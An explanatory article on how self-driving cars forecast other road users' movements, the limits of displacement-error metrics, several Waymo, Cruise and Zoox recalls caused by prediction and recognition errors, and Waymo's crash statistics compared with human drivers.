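A typical forecaster takes in each road user's recent movements and a map of the nearby lanes, then outputs several possible paths for that road user, each with a probability. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (Wang, 2026) describes a small forecaster that uses the last five seconds of movement of up to 48 road users within 100 metres. It outputs six possible versions of the next six seconds. One assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and direction, and the network learns the other five.

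The recordings used for training show what road users did next, so nobody has to label their intentions. The training program gives the network five seconds of a scene and compares its forecasts with what happened in the next six. It then corrects only the learned version that came closest, and adjusts the probabilities to favour versions that came close. Over many scenes, one version can come to specialise in left turns and another in stopping. Wang trained on at most 5,000 short scenes. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) used about 500,000 hours of driving, or 57 years of non-stop driving by one car.

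*Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) mentions other ways to produce several futures. Some forecasters work out a path for each lane a road user could take, and others generate movement step by step, much as a language model generates words.

Forecasting each road user separately can produce implausible combinations. Suppose two cars reach a crossroads together and each has a 50 per cent chance of going first. A planner that treats the two forecasts as independent will calculate a 25 per cent chance that both go at once, although drivers rarely do this. A joint forecaster avoids the error by predicting whole scenes, in which one car goes and the other yields.

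The planner then tests its own candidate paths against the forecasts. In Wang's planner, a path that overlaps with another road user gets a penalty of 100 points, with smaller penalties for passing too close, making slow progress and giving an uncomfortable ride. The planner averages these penalties over the possible futures, weighting each future by its probability, so a collision in a future with a 30 per cent probability adds about 30 points.

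### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually score a forecast by its distance from what the road user really did. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) uses the two standard measures. If *ŷ*ₜ is the predicted position at step *t*, *y*ₜ is the real one and the forecast has *T* steps, then

average displacement error (ADE) = (1/*T*) Σ ‖*ŷ*ₜ − *y*ₜ‖

final displacement error (FDE) = ‖*ŷ*_T − *y*_T‖.

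For example, if a forecast is off by 1 metre after one second, 2 metres after two and 3 metres after three, its ADE is 2 metres and its FDE is 3 metres. When a forecaster outputs several paths, many benchmarks score only the one closest to the actual path. These versions of the metrics are called minADE and minFDE.

Suppose a car is approaching a fork where 70 per cent of drivers turn left and 30 per cent turn right. In four seconds it will be on one of the two roads, which are 20 metres apart at that point. A forecaster that outputs a single path and is trained to minimise squared error will predict the average position, which is 0.3 × 20 = 6 metres from the left-hand road, on the grass between the roads, where the car will almost certainly not be.

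A forecaster that predicts six paths can cover both roads, but its forecast is harder to score. The table compares four forecasts, each with six equally likely paths, and assumes that every path on a road ends in exactly the right place for that turn.

| Where the six paths end | Expected FDE, averaged over the paths | Expected best-of-six FDE |
|---|---|---|
| All on the grass, 6 m from the left-hand road | 8.4 m | 8.4 m |
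| All on the left-hand road | 6.0 m | 6.0 m |
| Four on the left, two on the right | 8.7 m | 0 m |
| Two on the left, four on the right | 11.3 m | 0 m |

A forecaster that gets the odds nearly right and one that reverses them both get a perfect best-of-six score, but the difference matters to a planner considering the right-hand road. Under Wang's penalties, a path that would hit the other car if that car turned right should get a collision penalty of 30 points. The penalty is 33 points using the forecast in which two of the six paths turn right, and 67 using the one in which four do.

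*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* criticises best-of-several scores for a related reason. Nobody can tell in advance which path will be closest, so a lucky guess can make a forecaster look better than it is. The study instead averages the error over 20 paths. Averaging is also flawed, because in the table it gives a better score to the forecast that leaves out the right turn. Some benchmarks use the best-of-six error but add a penalty if the closest path had a low probability, which seems a better compromise.

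### Does a lower error mean better driving?

An open-loop test measures displacement error by comparing a forecast with a recording. In a closed-loop test, the car drives through a simulation, and its actions affect what happens next. A forecaster can do well in an open-loop test and still be of little help to the planner.

Predictions can fail because other road users react to the car. A driver in a recording may have slowed down because the recording car pulled out ahead. A forecast that the driver will slow down is then correct only if the self-driving car pulls out too. *nuPlan-R* (2025) criticises open-loop tests for ignoring such interactions and argues that existing closed-loop benchmarks model them unrealistically. Errors can also build up. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) measures position error and collisions every half-second to show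 how models trained without feedback drift off course.

Rare behaviour also barely affects the average error. If one driver in 10,000 runs a red light and the forecaster misplaces each of these drivers by 30 metres, the average rises by only 3 millimetres. The network also has few such drivers to learn from. The direction of an error matters too. Placing a lorry a metre too far along its own lane is usually harmless, but placing it a metre to the side could put it in the car's lane.

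Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested how well the usual forecast-accuracy scores predict driving quality. They ran one planner with three different forecasters through 9,059 scenarios and rated its driving on safety, comfort and efficiency. The car drove slightly worse in scenarios where the forecasts were more accurate, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.42 for ADE, FDE and their variants.

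These correlations compare scenarios, so they don't show that accurate forecasts cause bad driving. In a traffic jam, for example, forecasting is easy but progress is slow. The results for collisions are more informative. The correlations between forecast accuracy and collisions were between 0.00 and 0.12, so forecast error was almost useless for predicting whether the car would crash. Da and colleagues propose a score that rewards varied forecasts in complicated scenes. It did better, but its correlation with overall driving quality was only 0.18 to 0.27.

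Distelzweig and colleagues tested this more directly by giving planners perfect forecasts, meaning the actual future movements of surrounding traffic in the simulation. These are the results for DTPP, a planner that forecasts how other road users will respond to each of its possible paths. The driving scores run from 0 to 100.

| Forecasts supplied to DTPP | 1,118 mostly ordinary scenarios | 80 rare, interactive scenarios |
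|---|---|---|
| Its own | 68.2 | 37.3 |
| Perfect | 64.0 | 25.1 |
| None | 54.8 | 21.7 |

In one scenario, the planner DTPP hit a pedestrian when given a perfect forecast but avoided the same pedestrian when using its own inaccurate one. DTPP learned to weigh its options using its own forecasts, which may explain why it performed worse with a better one. But the other planners in the study gained less than 1.5 points from perfect forecasts in ordinary scenarios, and those tested on rare scenarios did worse with perfect forecasts than with their own.

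The range of paths the planners considered seems to have been a bigger limitation. Even a perfect forecast is of little use to a planner that considers only bad paths. A simple rule-based planner scored 42 on the rare scenarios with 15 candidate paths and 43 with 60 similar ones. With 60 paths that varied more and included lane changes, it scored 64. Forecasts still matter, since every planner did worse without them. The rule-based planner normally forecasts that everyone will keep a constant speed and direction. Without that forecast, its score on ordinary scenarios fell from about 92 to 40.

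The gap also appears when the forecast concerns the car's own path. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven driving systems and found no significant relationship between displacement error and closed-loop driving score (rank correlation −0.36, *p* = 0.43), though seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate one. UniAD had the lowest error (0.73) but the second-worst driving score (37.7), while Hydra-NeXt had a higher error (0.92) and the best driving score (65.9). A score based on collision risk, staying on the road, progress and comfort, rather than displacement, correlated much more strongly with driving score (0.90 across eight systems).

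Forecasts with the same measured error can still lead a car to drive differently. The experiment by the other Wang kept every predicted path and probability but removed the link between the car's own movement and the response of the traffic. The displacement errors stayed the same, yet the planner chose a different path in 3.0 per cent of cases, or 8.1 per cent when its choices depended more strongly on that link. The experiment could not show whether the new choices were better or worse.

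In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, open-loop and closed-loop results improved together when Waymo used more computing power to train models of one design. Wang, Jiang and their co-authors add that this relationship does not hold between different designs. Forecast error therefore seems to be a reasonable guide for improving one system but a poor one for choosing between systems.

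### Braking for a turn that never came

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. A Toyota Prius was approaching at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the Prius would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard partway through its turn. The Prius instead left the turn lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. Missy Cummings writes in IEEE Spectrum that passengers in both cars were injured.

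The lane markings supported the forecast, but the Prius's speed was strong evidence against it. Cummings says the turn was physically impossible at that speed. A turn with a radius of 10 metres at 40 mph would need more than 3 g of sideways grip, and ordinary tyres provide about 1 g at most. The driver could have slowed to 20 mph first, but that would have taken about 15 metres of hard braking. If the Prius was still doing 40 mph within about 15 metres of the corner, it was almost certainly going straight on.

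Stopping was the more serious mistake, because if the forecast was wrong and the Prius went straight on, the stationary Cruise car would be in its way. Cruise defended stopping as the option with the least potential for a serious collision, and the police found the Prius driver, who was speeding in the wrong lane, most at fault. But a driverless car has to cope with people who drive like that.

Cruise counted one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. It suspended these turns until it updated the software on 6 July, and said the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the collision. The recall covered 80 driving systems.

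### One pickup, two collisions

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck was driving in the central turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car came up behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

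Waymo (2024) said its software mispredicted the pickup's movement because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup. Waymo has not published the predicted path, but the forecaster may have relied on the direction the pickup was facing, which is normally an excellent predictor of where a vehicle will go. Here the tow truck determined where the pickup went, much as the front half of an articulated bus determines where the rear half goes. Simply extrapolating from the pickup's recent positions would probably have been more accurate.

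The second collision shows a disadvantage of running the same software across a fleet. A second human driver might well have noticed the odd angle and kept back, but the second Waymo car had the same forecaster as the first and made the same mistake. Waymo began sending out an update nine days later and finished on 12 January. In February it filed the recall, which covered 444 vehicles.

### A car that stopped instead of pulling out

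Zoox's May 2025 recall concerned a prediction that was too certain. On 8 April, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a passenger car that had approached its lane from the side. According to Zoox's explanation, quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, the robotaxi predicted that the other car would keep moving, so it slowed down and steered right. That would have taken it behind the other car, but the other car stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass, so steering right took the robotaxi towards it.

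NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the defect as an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a vehicle that edges out of a driveway and then stops. Zoox's public statement instead described the vehicle as "quickly approaching". Drivers creep forward both when they are about to pull out and when they only want a better view. A prediction system should treat both as possible until the vehicle's movement makes clear which the driver is doing.

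Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, probably because a slower car has time to recover when the forecast proves wrong. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 mph and 23 metres from 40 mph. Nobody was injured in the crash, but Zoox paused its driverless cars afterwards, updated the software by 17 April and recalled 270 vehicles.

### Waymo and the school buses

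Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The arm is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) why its cars could drive on when they were waiting for a school bus. The cars already had a feature that makes them move out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. It helps when a car is blocking a city bus that is trying to leave its stop. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking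 the bus or another priority vehicle, and the older feature then made it drive on.

The filing does not specify exactly what the new method predicted. It may have predicted the bus's departure too early, which would make a car waiting nearby look like an obstacle. Displacement error would barely have revealed this mistake. If a forecaster predicts that a bus will set off three seconds early at a gentle 1 m/s², the predicted position is only 4.5 metres off after those three seconds. The consequence was serious because another software feature acted on the forecast. Testing the forecaster by itself could easily have missed this, since that feature had not caused the problem before the forecasts changed.

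The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had gone back in. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

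The school districts' counts were higher. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports 19 cases in Austin. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's total had reached 20 citations by 1 December. Waymo refused the district's request to stop driving there while children were getting on and off buses. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded six cases since May.

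At least eight of the Austin citations were therefore not among the 12 that Waymo linked to the defect, and some of the Atlanta cases may have happened before the August release. The incident that prompted the federal investigation also looks different from the failure in the filing. The car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. In a letter of 3 December, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the paths it had predicted for other road users. Those records could show which incidents began with a wrong prediction.

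With the remedy, cars no longer prioritise getting out of a school bus's way over staying stopped for its lights or stop arm. This change is sensible because a driver must stay stopped for those signals whatever the bus is about to do, so the software doesn't need to predict this. The update also improved the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways, which the filing does not describe.

But the violations continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. The car moved off because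 a person gave it a wrong answer, not because it had calculated that it was in the way, so the November remedy alone could not have prevented this case.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether a recall remedy had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The remedy may have been incomplete, or the later incidents may have had other causes, as in January. One aim of the query is to identify those causes, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation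 leads to a citation only if a camera or witness records it.

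## Why have cars driven into closed lanes and flooded roads?

A closed freeway lane may have no single object that means "closed", unlike a stopped school bus, which has its own signal for drivers to wait. Drivers infer the closure from a row of cones, a sign on the ramp or a patrol car weaving slowly across the road. Driving software can detect and locate all of these objects and still treat them as separate things to steer around. Waymo's recall filings for 2026 list 24 incidents in which its driverless cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones. Another car drove into a flooded road after detecting the water.

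### A gap between cones

Suppose cones 40 metres apart separate a closed lane from an open one. A car 2 metres wide is travelling at 25 metres per second (56 mph) and changes lane by moving sideways at 1.25 metres per second. It needs 1.6 seconds to get its full width across the line of cones. In that time it travels 40 metres, so it can just fit between two cones. A planner that checked only for collisions with detected objects would accept this path, and might even choose it over others because a closed lane is often the emptiest one on the road.

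One remedy is to make the software join neighbouring cones into an imaginary wall. It then has to work out which cones belong together and which side of the wall is closed, since the same straight row can close the lane on its left or right. Drivers can tell which side is closed from the slant at the start of the row, from arrow boards and from where other traffic goes. Cones also stand beside parked vans or stay on the road after work has finished, and joining those into a wall would make the software treat an open road as closed.

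A ramp closure sign is difficult for another reason. The stored map shows the ramp as a normal way onto the freeway, and there may be no barrier across it, so the software has to give one sign priority over both the map and a clear view of empty road.

### From Phoenix to the June recall

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Five more such incidents happened on 19 April. A Waymo safety committee began reviewing them the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures.

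On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car drove through a construction zone that month. He remembers construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and says the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

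Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to file a recall, which covered 3,871 driving systems. It began updating the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance, and let its remote staff do more for a car that had entered one.

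### Failing to recognise a closure, or ranking it too low

In the June filing, Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Because of that wording, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the Bay Area entries each cause explains. For Phoenix, Waymo mentions only the failure to recognise the closure. It does not identify the other hazards, which might have been debris, a merging lorry or a stopped car.

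If the software fails to recognise a closure, its scene model wrongly shows the closed lane as open. The planner can also choose a closed lane when the scene model is correct, because the software ranks the closure too low. An invented example shows the difference, using a planner that weights penalties by probability, like the one Wang tested. A hazard ahead adds 30 penalty points to any path that stays in the open lane, and the table shows the points for a path into the closed one.

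| Penalty for entering a closed lane | Software 20 per cent sure the lane is closed | Software 90 per cent sure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 4 points: car enters | 18 points: car enters |
| 100 points | 20 points: car enters | 90 points: car stays out |

If the penalty for entering a closed lane is 20 points, better recognition cannot keep the car out, because the closed lane would have a lower total penalty than the open one even at 100% confidence that it is closed. If the penalty is 100 points, the car enters only when the software has less than full confidence that the lane is closed, so better recognition solves the problem. Waymo therefore had good reason to change both the recognition and the ranking.

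A self-driving car is sometimes right to treat another hazard as more serious than a lane closure. Swerving between two cones into an empty lane is better than hitting a stopped lorry at 60 mph. But the car can often brake in its own lane instead, and the closed lane may have workers, machinery or a missing stretch of road that its sensors cannot detect yet.

A hazard in the next lane also doesn't justify staying in the construction zone. The defect described in the filing is that cars may enter these zones and "drive at speed" in them. After passing the hazard, a car whose software had recognised the closure should have slowed down and looked for a way out. So either the software still had not recognised the zone, or it gave too little weight to being inside one. Slowing down is the most useful part of the June remedy because it helps in both cases. A car needs more than four times as much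 road to stop from 65 mph as from 30 mph.

### Slowing down for a flood

The flood recall is a clearer case of a wrong response, because the software had detected the danger. On 20 April, the day after the five Phoenix entries, an empty Waymo car detected potentially too-deep water on a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather and that nobody was hurt.

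The software could not confirm that the water was too deep. Slowing down is a sensible response to many uncertain detections, because a shape that might be a pedestrian, for example, becomes clearer as the car gets closer. But getting closer doesn't reveal the depth of muddy water, which hides the road at any distance. The car could estimate the depth by comparing the water level with road heights in its stored map, but only if the map is detailed enough.

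Slowing down is also the right response to shallow water, where the main danger is that the tyres lose their grip at speed. But in deep water a car floats even if it is moving slowly. A 2,200-kilogram car with an underside of 8 square metres floats once the water is about 28 centimetres above the underside. If the car has 15 centimetres of ground clearance, the water is then a little over 40 centimetres deep. A current can push the car off the road before the water gets that deep.

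Waymo does not explain in the filing why the car kept going, but the speed of the road may have mattered, because the recall covers only higher-speed roads. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, so a planner may require stronger evidence of danger before stopping there. If that is what happened, the software either overestimated the danger of stopping or underestimated the danger of deep water. Either would be an error in prioritizing dangers, as in the ranking of freeway hazards.

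The recall covered 3,791 driving systems. On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if there was a high risk of flooding on fast roads. It filed these restrictions as an interim remedy on 6 May, while the final remedy was still in development. NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy.

### Eleven more incidents and a traffic break

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn, after the freeway remedy had seemed to work through the summer. Rivers reports that the filing for the next freeway recall, 26E086, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

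One group of three cars entered an active construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates this to 5 November, citing Jonathan Groveman, a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). So the three cars in the filing's 9 November entry were probably a separate group.

On 6 November another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, usually so that crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he had never heard of traffic breaks when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car anyway.

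Judged only by its motion, the patrol car is a slow vehicle that keeps leaving lanes free beside it. The Waymo car tried to pass through one of these openings and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. If it had got past, it could have driven at speed towards people who believed the road was empty.

The June software improved the car's response to emergency vehicles but, according to the filing, only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on a stretch of freeway with no cones or construction signs, so the car may never have used the improved response.

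Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), this was the second freeway pause since the service began, after the one in May. It would be the third if the April restrictions are counted, though it is unclear from the filing how widely those applied.

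Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November, the same day as its recall over the hidden traffic officer. Both recalls cover the same 4,488 vehicles, which have fifth- or sixth-generation systems, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth generation. On 30 November Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime.

### Why the June remedy did not hold

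Waymo has not publicly explained why the June remedy fell short. The November filing describes the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so recognition was still part of the problem after the update meant to improve it.

A likely reason is that the 13 incidents in April and May happened on only three days, and perhaps at a few sites. Engineers can correct how the software handles the layouts at those sites without making it reliable at the next closure, where the cones may be further apart or half hidden by a lorry. This would be another example of distribution shift.

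More driving may also have contributed. Waymo expanded its Californian service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fleet passes 500 freeway closures a day and enters one in every 1,000, or one every two days. If a remedy prevented 90 per cent of these entries, the fleet would still enter a closed lane about once every 20 days.

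Testing such a remedy on real roads takes a long time. For Waymo to be 95 per cent confident that its cars enter fewer than one in 10,000 closures, they would have to encounter about 30,000 in a row without entering one, which would take 60 days at 500 closures a day. Waymo's cars began returning to freeways nine days after the update started. The company can also test in simulation and with people at the wheel, but simulated closures are only useful if they include the unusual layouts that cause the errors.

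The update may well have reduced the error rate, since no Waymo car is known to have entered a closure between the return in late June and the start of October. But Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars got better or met fewer difficult closures.

### What limits, maps and remote staff can do

If Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, they can't drive into closed freeway lanes. But longer routes take more time and cost Waymo more money, and the software still has the same weakness, so a car could still misread cones on a city street.

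Limits that depend on the weather are less certain, because someone has to predict which roads will flood and when the water will clear. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. This happened after the restrictions of 20 April, which suggests that those restrictions were too narrow. However, they were aimed at higher-speed roads, and some of the flooded streets may have been slower.

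Maps work well for closures that road authorities announce in advance. If the map marks a ramp as closed from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., the car can choose another route without reading the sign. But crews start early or finish late, and they move cones as the work progresses. A traffic break is even harder to map because it moves along the road and may last only minutes. Leaving a closure off the map is worse than keeping one that has ended, because it can send the car into a work site rather than on an unnecessary detour.

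A map can keep the rest of a fleet from repeating one car's mistake. At least 15 of the 24 incidents happened in groups of three or more on a single day. If the cars in a group entered at the same place, Waymo could have prevented most of the repeats, though not the first entry, by closing that stretch of road on the map for its whole fleet after the first car drove in.

Remote staff can often understand a scene that the software has misread, but they need time to look at it. In the 2023 crash, Cruise's staff took up to five seconds just to connect to the car, and a car at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in that time. Remote staff are therefore more useful for getting a car out of a construction zone than for keeping it from entering, and the June filing describes their new role that way. To get their help earlier, the software would have to slow the car and request advice, which it will do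 only if it detects something unusual. Staff also make mistakes, as one did in January when responding to a Waymo car's query about a school bus. California's new rules set training requirements for these workers, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

### A hazard without a collision

Waymo says the incidents in the November freeway recall caused no collisions or injuries. It calls its two November recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology, and it plans to continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

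The DMV called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering active construction zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. It added that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May ones. The new state rules allow the department to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions. The department banned driverless operation and testing on freeways but let Waymo's service continue on other streets, which was much narrower than its suspension of Cruise's permits in 2023.

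Eleven incidents without a collision are weak evidence of safety. If each entry had a 24 per cent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 11. The real risk is probably far lower, since the cars still detect and avoid people and machinery in a closed lane. Hogan therefore expects that the car at the traffic break would not have done much harm, though he still thinks the pause was right.

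The DMV's argument about repeated failures is stronger than any estimate from so few cases. Road workers stand in a closed lane because they expect traffic to stay out of it, and Waymo had already told regulators once that it had fixed the problem. To get the ban lifted, the company has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV has not said publicly how many closures the cars must handle without a mistake.

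## How often do these errors occur, and which ones lead to crashes?

The 11 closed-lane incidents in Waymo's November recall caused no collisions, so they do not appear in any crash statistics. Crash statistics do measure harm directly, however, and for one company they now cover a very large number of miles driven.

### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

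| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The difference between Waymo and human drivers varies greatly by type of crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The figures are 93 and 7 for crashes that injured pedestrians, and 169 and 88 for rear-end crashes. Rear-end crashes therefore make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the Waymo is usually the vehicle in front.

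The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They cover passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 0.68 × 3.77 = 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower.

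Waymo's crash rate counts crashed vehicles per mile, so it should be compared with a human crash rate calculated the same way. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, two vehicles have crashed in 200 miles, or one per 100 miles. Counting the collision as one crash in 200 miles would make human drivers look about twice as safe as they are.

### How fair is the comparison?

Waymo's evaluations of its own safety are not independent, but the company publishes the underlying data, and peer-reviewed papers describe the method. Teoh and colleagues, who work for an institute funded by insurers, reached a similar result without correcting for unreported human crashes. They found that over 50 million miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer of the more serious crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. But they had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, because no federal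 rule requires companies to publish it.

The choice of benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues get 1.27. Their figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, and leaves out unreported crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate was about 76 per cent below even this lower benchmark, though that result is based on only five Waymo crashes.

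Empty cars also improve Waymo's figures, since a car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered serious enough to report, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen by the same 82 per cent. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

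The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, which probably makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo. The share of Waymo's miles driven overnight is about four times the average person's, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, and human crash rates are higher late at night.

Another complaint is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend the average as a measure of how people really drive, but add that beating it does not make a car "safe". Sober, attentive drivers would set a harder standard to meet, but nobody has reliable figures for how many miles they drive.

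The comparison is also limited in scope. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to Waymo's reliance on urban roads it has mapped in advance. The results don't cover freeways or heavy snow, and they apply only to Waymo. They also leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records omit vehicles that made no contact too. If a Waymo braked for a shadow and a motorcyclist fell while swerving around it, the crash would not count.

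None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the result. On city streets, Waymo's cars almost certainly injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

### Few crashes, recurring errors

Waymo's cars can misperceive the road regularly and still have this record, because most errors do not lead to an injury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car makes a serious error once every 10,000 miles and that one in 1,000 of those errors injures somebody. Over 271.3 million miles, the fleet would make about 27,000 serious errors, which would cause about 27 injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, so those 27 would barely affect the comparison.

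Waymo counted 16 collisions with chains and gates between 2022 and 2024, when its cars drove about 50 million driverless miles. That is roughly one every 3 million miles if all 16 cars were driverless. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 250 years to cover that distance. But Waymo's fleet drove 40 million miles in 2024 alone, which would mean about 13 such collisions at that rate. None of the 16 injured anyone, so they don't affect the injury figures.

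Human drivers also misperceive the road, often with worse results. Khan and colleagues cite a federal analysis of 1,183 crashes from the early 1990s, which attributed 44 per cent to recognition errors, such as inattention or looking without seeing, and another 14 per cent to drink, drowsiness or illness. Self-driving cars can avoid many of these crashes because they don't get drunk or distracted, but they can still fail to recognise objects such as a row of cones.

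### What test drivers reported

Injury rates don't show which part of the software failed. California's disengagement reports are more informative because they include a reason for each time a test car left autonomous mode. Khan and colleagues analysed the 14,778 reports for 2022 and 2023. Test drivers, rather than the software, initiated 86 per cent of the disengagements, sometimes only out of caution.

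| Category | Share in 2022 | Share in 2023 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 19% | 31% | 24% |
| Planning | 29% | 8% | 21% |
| Perception | 21% | 13% | 17% |
| System (hardware and software) | 12% | 24% | 17% |
| Control | 7% | 17% | 11% |
| Localisation (including map errors) | 11% | 6% | 9% |
| Causes outside the driving system | 2% | 1% | 1% |

The most common specific problem was wrongly predicting another road user's behaviour or path (24 per cent), followed by inaccurate object detection (12 per cent).

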